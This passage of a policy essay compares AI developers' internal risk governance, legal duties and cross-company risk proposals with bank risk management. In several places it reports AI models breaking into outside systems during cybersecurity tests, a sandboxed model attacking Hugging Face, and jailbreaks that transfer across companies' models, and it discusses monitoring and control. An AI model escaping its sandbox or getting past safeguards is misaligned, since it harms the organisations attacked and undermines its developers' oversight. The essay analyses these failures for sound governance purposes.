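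Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, became its responsible scaling officer in October 2024, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. His predecessor, Sam McCandlish, was the chief technology officer. Schuett puts both executives' jobs at the head of the first line. Stelling and colleagues could not tell from Anthropic's policy whether the responsible scaling officer belonged to the first line or the second, but the appointment of these two executives suggests the first.

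There are good reasons to choose someone like Kaplan. HBOS's risk directors had little expertise and could not veto a loan. A chief science officer understands the models, and the policy requires the officer's approval as well as the chief executive's. Both men are co-founders of Anthropic, which makes them harder to ignore or dismiss than Lehman's chief risk officer was.

One person has too many ways to settle a close case. When an estimate falls just short of a threshold, as METR's figure of 1.97 did, the officer can decide which indicator to trust or what counts as progress, or join the chief executive in asking the board to change the definition. Anthropic declared the AI research threshold met in November, so it did not use this discretion to avoid the declaration, but a company shouldn't have to rely on the officer's restraint.

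Anthropic requires much more independence from external reviewers, who can only comment on a Risk Report, than from the officer who approves it. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company.

### What the board, the Trust and the reviewers can do

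The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust do not have to approve a Risk Report unless it relies heavily on the risks from other developers' models. They receive it after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have decided, so any objection comes late.

Besides its powers over external reviews, the Trust has had a right to regular briefings since April 2026. Its greatest power is over the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Trust elects most of the directors, while the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share. Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep running the company, and thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the Trust is more likely to notice a broken procedure than a bad estimate of risk.

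About once a year, Anthropic also pays an outside party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report came out on time with the right approvals without asking whether the risk was low. HBOS's central risk department had the same limitation when it reviewed loans.

Anthropic also promises a regular internal review, but its policy doesn't require the reviewers to be independent of the people they review, so it isn't clear that the review counts as an internal audit.

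The policy's procedures for reporting violations are stronger, and have improved since the twelve-developer study scored version 2.2. Staff can now take a complaint to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, a board member must be one of the people who can receive it. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those Anthropic could not substantiate. Anthropic also promises to protect staff from retaliation and not to use contracts to stop them raising safety concerns in public.

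### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two leading developers divide these jobs differently. Their columns below describe the frameworks they had in 2025, as Stelling and colleagues recorded them. Either company may have changed its arrangements since.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the evidence | Internal experts | Safety Advisory Group | An "appropriate governance function" |
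| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | Not specified |
| Role of the board | Usually hears afterwards | A committee can reverse decisions | Not specified |
| Internal audit | Internal review, independence not specified | Not mentioned | Governance reviews, no details |
| Outside checks | Yearly review of procedure, some reviews of Risk Reports | Security audits, tests of safeguards | Possible use of outside experts |

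OpenAI has a standing committee, the Safety Advisory Group, whose job includes challenging management. Anthropic has no such committee. But the group can only advise, and OpenAI's leadership can decide without it. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has more power, since it can demand information and overturn a decision, but only if somebody tells it about the decision. In the ExploitGym case, the problem began with a test that on-call staff treated as routine.

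Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that might review a model, but version 3.0 replaced their names with the general phrase in the table. The councils may still do the same work, but outsiders can't tell from the framework who is responsible.

### Shares and the stock market

HBOS tied its risk staff's pay to the results of the business, which gave them a reason to please it. AI developers can create a similar problem by paying staff partly in shares. Suppose a safety researcher has shares worth $3 million, and delaying a model would lower the share price by 10%. The researcher would lose $300,000 if the company followed their recommendation to delay.

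These stakes have become very large. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed to list its shares on Nasdaq, and press reports in September said it could be worth close to $2 trillion. Its founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, according to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). This reduces their personal incentive but doesn't remove it. A founder with $10 billion of shares would keep $2 billion, and might care a great deal about what the other $8 billion could do for charity.

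Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic created five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public. Together with the founders' special share, this structure makes it hard for impatient investors to force the company to move faster. It does not address the shares that founders and staff own themselves.

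Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form meant to let directors weigh the public good against profit. Experts told Ortutay that the company has wide leeway in measuring that good. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come when public benefit "becomes costly".

Evidence that owning shares has changed a safety decision is harder to find. Anthropic's share price rose after it announced a delay in November 2026, so caution doesn't always cost shareholders money. But owning shares gives staff only a limited reason to avoid a catastrophe, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

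Owning shares can also discourage people from speaking out. Under OpenAI's exit agreements until 2024, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped these terms after they became public, and said it had never used them to take anyone's shares.

### Resignations and a shared belief

Researchers have left both companies over safety. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken second place to products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

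The best documented recent case is Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He believed that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as careful.

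Coxon was not a risk officer, and he left by choice, so his case does not show that Anthropic punishes people for objecting. Two senior colleagues then publicly supported parts of his account while still working there. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. He thought companies carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

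Staff probably would not have made such statements if they had expected to lose their jobs for them. There is also little sign of the promotion problem at HBOS, where the post of risk director was a step towards running a division. A co-founder who is already chief science officer has little left to be promoted to. Less senior staff may still worry about their careers, and there would be no record of any concerns they kept to themselves.

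Shared belief is the more serious problem at Anthropic, and it differs from the shared belief at the banks. HBOS's leaders thought their property loans were safe, so strong evidence of danger might have changed their minds. Many people at Anthropic already think AI is extremely dangerous, but they continue because they think it is better to have a careful company at the front than a careless one. A risk officer who agrees with them can therefore accept every warning about a model and still approve it.

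The belief that a careful company should race to lead in AI may be correct. But almost any bad news about AI can support it, since greater danger makes it seem more important for a careful company to lead. Resignations can also strengthen the belief within a company. If three people in a team of ten disagree with the strategy and two of them leave, the share of dissenters falls from 30% to 12.5%. An outside reviewer, or a board member who never accepted the argument for racing, is more useful for testing the belief than another well-informed colleague.

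Some employees who stay also dissent. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automation of AI research. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that chief executives joined the calls for a slowdown soon after Coxon resigned. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI have argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. Nolan points out that the consequences can be worse when such models depart from those intentions.

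### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed rules on internal governance. Its AI Act places duties on companies whose models pose systemic risks, and they can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did in 2025. Signatories commit to deciding who owns each risk, who monitors it, who provides independent assurance and who oversees the whole process. They also commit not to retaliate against staff who take concerns about systemic risk to the authorities.

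One way to satisfy the Code is to have these risks monitored by an executive who does not also run research or product development. A chief science officer does not seem to qualify, but Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025 and may have given this role to someone else. The AI Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine companies for breaking the Act's rules on such models.

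California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they govern the risks of models they use only internally. It also bars them from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires them to give those employees an anonymous way to report dangers. A researcher who trains models, as Coxon did, might not be covered, although California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report illegal conduct. New York's RAISE Act, which also requires large developers to have a safety framework, was due to take effect in January 2027.

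The Californian law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for a developer that breaks its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A fine of that size would hardly matter to a company worth $2 trillion. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a developer that writes only that it "may" consult an auditor does not break its framework if it never consults one.

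## Risks shared across AI developers

A risk officer at an AI developer can see how that company's models fail, but usually not whether other companies' models would fail in the same way at the same time. Similarly, each bank that bought insurance from AIG could judge its own contract but not see how much AIG would owe to all of them at once. AI developers have at least five things in common that could make their failures coincide, though the evidence for some is much better than for others.

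### Why failures might coincide

The leading developers train their models in broadly the same way. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the outputs that score best. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes the industry's many other techniques as mostly ways to harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

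Models from different companies also have some of the same faults. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. When researchers recreated the British government's test of Mythos 5, they found similar behaviour in other developers' models. Similar training may not be the cause, because the companies had also given their models similar tasks with the usual safeguards turned off.

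An attack on one company's models may also work on another's. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, argues that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, could spread to similar systems before any company had time to respond. He offers no measurements, but in 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues had tested whether one attack could work on several companies' models. They designed strings of nonsense text to get past the safeguards of openly available models, and the same strings often worked on OpenAI's and Google's models, though rarely on Anthropic's. Those models are now very old, so the study shows that an attack can work across companies but not how often that happens today.

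Developers increasingly share evaluators too. METR and AISI have both assessed Anthropic's models. Apollo Research is starting to place evaluators inside OpenAI, and its *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic. A shared evaluator could miss the same danger at two companies, though these examples don't show that this has happened.

Michael Hsu, a former head of the agency that supervises America's national banks, wrote for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that investors and regulators had treated everything rated AAA as low risk, from company bonds to super-senior tranches. If a few evaluators' judgments of AI systems came to matter as much as AAA ratings did, an error in one evaluator's method would affect every company that relied on it.

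Developers also use AI to check other AI. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more alike, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. According to Hsu, some banks run a second AI model to catch the first one's errors, but this works only if the two models make different errors. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that one of the main tools OpenAI and other companies use to check for misbehaviour was becoming less effective (Fortune, 2026). If such a tool weakens at several companies at once, they share a risk even if their models have nothing else in common.

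Finally, competition could push every company to test less. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that executives and researchers increasingly believe they can't safely slow the race on their own. This is good evidence that they feel the pressure, but it doesn't show how much testing they have cut. Companies can also resist the pressure, since OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 and Anthropic delayed its next model in November.

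### When a shared failure is worse

Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous ability in their models. If they use separate tests that fail independently, there is a 41% chance that at least one misses it, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance that all five do. If they all use the same test, both chances are 10%.

It is better for developers to share a test if one dangerous model is enough to cause a catastrophe. Sharing is worse if the world needs some developers' models to stay safe when others fail, for example to help defend against a cyberattack. Banks were mostly in the second situation, because the financial system can usually cope with one failed bank if healthy banks can buy its assets.

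### Mehta's reporting layer

Mehta, of the AI safety programme MATS, argues that current safety frameworks resemble bank rules that protect one institution at a time. After 2008, regulators added macroprudential rules for risks that build up across the whole financial system. He proposes similar rules for the models that developers use internally, which are often their most capable and least regulated.

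The first part is a system through which company staff, outside testers and government evaluators would report dangerous abilities, signs that a model was escaping control, security breaches and faults in a model's alignment. A government coordinator would rank the reports by severity and send each to one of four expert groups, which cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each group would have agreed on responses beforehand, such as cutting a system off from the network.

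The coordinator would also look for patterns and raise an alarm if the same kind of jailbreak worked at two or more companies within a reporting period, or if several companies crossed a dangerous capability threshold at about the same time.

The events of 2026 suggest this could help. If OpenAI had reported in May that its agents were reaching the internet, Anthropic might have searched its own records nearly two months earlier. But the team that saw the behaviour would have had to recognise that it was worth reporting, and the information did not reach the right people even inside OpenAI.

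Mehta proposes a voluntary pilot in the United States, run by two Commerce Department agencies. Neither agency can currently require companies to report AI incidents. He also takes seriously the risk that a government would abuse the system, for instance to spy on companies or punish those out of political favour. His safeguards include legal limits on how officials can use the data, and powers that expire unless legislators renew them.

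### Three buffers and a trigger

The second part of the proposal tells developers how strict their controls should be. Its main measure, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

**ECAR = C × A × R**

- **C** is the model's effective training compute, in arithmetic operations.
- **A** is its autonomy, from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous system in the industry so far.
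- **R** is its reach, from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most widely deployed model.

In Mehta's example, a company uses a model internally as a research agent. The model's compute is 3 × 10²⁶ operations, its autonomy is 0.70 and its reach is 0.15, so its ECAR is about 3.2 × 10²⁵. But the company has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and reach as high as 0.25. The coordinator uses these higher values, which give an ECAR of about 6.4 × 10²⁵. That puts the model in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10²⁵, whereas full disclosure might have kept it in a lower one.

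The second measure, Cumulative Red-Team Hours, counts the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Each hour counts for less if the tester is not independent or has limited access. The third, the Alignment Robustness Score, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar situations.

| Who tested the example model | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
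|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| A paid outside team | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours and a robustness score of 0.75. The model has 588 hours and a score of 0.62. The company must therefore isolate it further, stop it from writing to the software pipeline, give it no new users or tools, and commission an independent evaluation. Mehta stresses that all these thresholds are illustrative.

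Mehta proposes a Capability Surge Index to help decide when to tighten the rules for everyone. It combines the recent growth of ECAR at the largest developers with two faster signals: results that cross a threshold for dangerous capabilities, and the rate of improvement on standard tests of AI agents. The index would not tighten the rules automatically. The coordinator would have to respond to it publicly but could decide how far to go, as bank regulators do when lending grows unusually fast compared with the economy. The rules would relax when progress slowed.

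This would counteract a problem with VaR limits, which let banks take larger positions when markets were calm. But slower progress doesn't make existing models safer. Mehta argues for relaxing the rules mainly on political grounds, because he thinks rules that are sometimes relaxed are more likely to survive a change of government.

The formula also has a weakness that Mehta treats as an advantage. It measures autonomy against the industry's most autonomous system, so that system always scores 1. If every company's agents became twice as autonomous, their scores would not change, and the ECAR part of the index would not reflect the increase. The tests of AI agents might still detect it.

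ECAR could also understate the risk from sandboxed models. The OpenAI research model that attacked Hugging Face was supposed to be in a sandbox, yet a sandboxed model has almost no reach, so its ECAR would be close to zero, much as UBS's hedged tranches added almost nothing to its VaR. Mehta therefore sets a small minimum reach for very capable models. If the minimum were 0.05, a fully autonomous model with the example's compute would score 1.5 × 10²⁵, less than a third of the level for the strictest tier.

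### What capital does that testing hours cannot

Bank capital covers losses after they happen, as it did at JPMorgan in 2012. But if a model escapes and causes damage, the developer can't use its 1,000 hours of testing to repair that damage.

Mehta's buffers are therefore more like a bank's risk limits and model reviews than its capital. Some could still be very useful. For example, cutting a model off from the network limits the damage whatever the cause, so it helps even if the developer has misjudged the danger, as long as the isolation holds.

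Capital requirements also make risk expensive. At the standard 8%, a bank that takes on another $10 billion of risk-weighted assets needs $800 million more capital. The company in Mehta's example is 412 weighted hours short. Its own staff could make up the shortfall with about 1,370 more hours of testing, which at $200 an hour would cost about $275,000, a trivial sum for a leading AI developer. The required independent evaluation would cost more, and Mehta wants to discount hours that repeat earlier tests. But the ban on new users and tools would restrain a company far more than the price of testing.

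Regulators could make developers hold real capital as well. That capital could compensate the victims of a cyberattack, but no amount of money could undo a catastrophe that killed a large share of humanity. Mehta's closest substitute for recovery is a plan, written in advance, for safely shutting down a dangerous model. The plan may limit the harm, but only if the developer notices the problem in time and still controls the model.

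Mehta acknowledges most of these limits. He notes that AI has no equivalent of a balance sheet for auditors to check, no market that constantly reprices a developer's risk, and no central bank to step in if the buffers fail. He also raises the objection that ratios and tiers might give false assurance, and answers that regulators should test and correct the measures in a pilot before relying on them.

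### The dispute over perplexity

Mehta combines several measures, while OpenAI has proposed basing common limits on one, perplexity, which Pachocki suggested on 22 November 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, backed the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that developers should agree on limits to how capable AI can become relative to people, and should pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient.

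Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If a model always gives the correct next word fragment a probability of 50%, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 0.69 in this example. A lower loss means better predictions. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76.

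Developers already track this measure and can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. It also reflects improvements in efficiency, which a limit on computing power alone would miss. METR's Ajeya Cotra called it a natural measure to build limits around.

Kaplan (2026) gave Anthropic's reply on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's loss figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit on loss would lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

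OpenAI's models support his first point. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a general capability index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the progress in that period came after pretraining. Anyone who watched only the loss would have thought AI had almost stopped improving. UBS's average VaR was similarly steady from 2006 to 2007.

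In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much a cap would slow progress. Among reasoning models with public weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as the best models' capability (range 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this result applies to the leading companies, but if it does, a cap would at most halve the pace, and two years of normal progress would take nearly four. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies under a cap would put more effort into the later stages of training.

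Loss is also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure it on their own private code, so 0.76 at one doesn't mean the same as 0.76 at the other. Developers could agree on a common test, but a company that wanted to stay under the limit might then train its model on less material like the test, which would make the model look weaker than it was. Banks under-reported VaR for a similar reason.

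An AI model's loss does not correspond to a known level of danger. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. By contrast, a VaR of $100 million had a defined meaning, even when the estimate was wrong.

According to Kaplan, Pachocki wants limits based on loss "and other measurements", and OpenAI has not proposed relying on perplexity alone. But banks had other measurements too, and a single figure still dominated because it was easy to compare and regulators had tied capital requirements to it. Regulators have since limited how much a bank can gain from a model that makes its risk look low. Under the latest Basel rules, if a bank's own models put its risk-weighted assets at $60 billion and the standard method gives $100 billion, the bank must use at least $72.5 billion.

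The proposal also lacks most of what would make it binding. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the essay, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, since OpenAI put itself at some disadvantage by publishing figures that were useful to competitors, but the proposal is not yet a limit without a number and someone to check it.

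### Whether developers can regulate themselves

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that companies can raise one another's standards through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

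The person who gave this account benefits from it, but other evidence also supports it. Eleven companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first. Anthropic published its loss figures twelve days after OpenAI did, and both companies now work with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer. Voluntary measures can also take effect faster than laws, and the companies know more about their models than any regulator does.

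INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* was written after seven AI companies agreed to voluntary commitments with the White House in 2023. It calls self-regulation "required, but insufficient", and argues that good risk management at each company may still fail to deal with risks to the whole system and that hardly any attempts at self-regulation in technology have succeeded.

The first of these arguments is the most convincing. Even a company that follows its own policy perfectly cannot see a jailbreak spreading among its rivals, and it has little reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits them. A voluntary standard also matters most for the least careful company, which can ignore it. OpenAI argues that shared rules are needed to keep cautious developers from falling behind.

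Government oversight can fail too, as when the SEC didn't make Lehman follow its own risk limits. If supervisors simply accept a company's own judgement, supervision can fail in the same way as self-regulation.

Amodei does not treat the Race to the Top as a substitute for law. In his November 2026 essay he proposed legislation based on five principles:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
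2. Models must undergo testing and auditing.
3. Embedded evaluators must work inside the companies.
4. Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without human control.
5. Government and industry must pace the frontier of AI as a whole.

The first two largely resemble the pre-2008 requirements that banks measure their risks and have auditors review the process. The third is closer to the teams of supervisors who work inside the largest banks. Amodei wants these evaluators to have access similar to an employee's, which would make it harder for a company to leave something like Archstone out of its figures.

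The fourth and fifth go further, because they would restrict a developer even if its own assessment found no problem. They are also the only two that directly address competition. If every company has to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research, as Amodei suggests, none falls behind the others by waiting. This works only among companies the law covers, so he also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

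The value of embedded evaluators would depend heavily on enforcement. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had access to the bank and had found many of its problems, but they were still preparing an enforcement agreement when it failed. An evaluator who finds a dangerous model will need someone with the authority to stop it within days or even hours.
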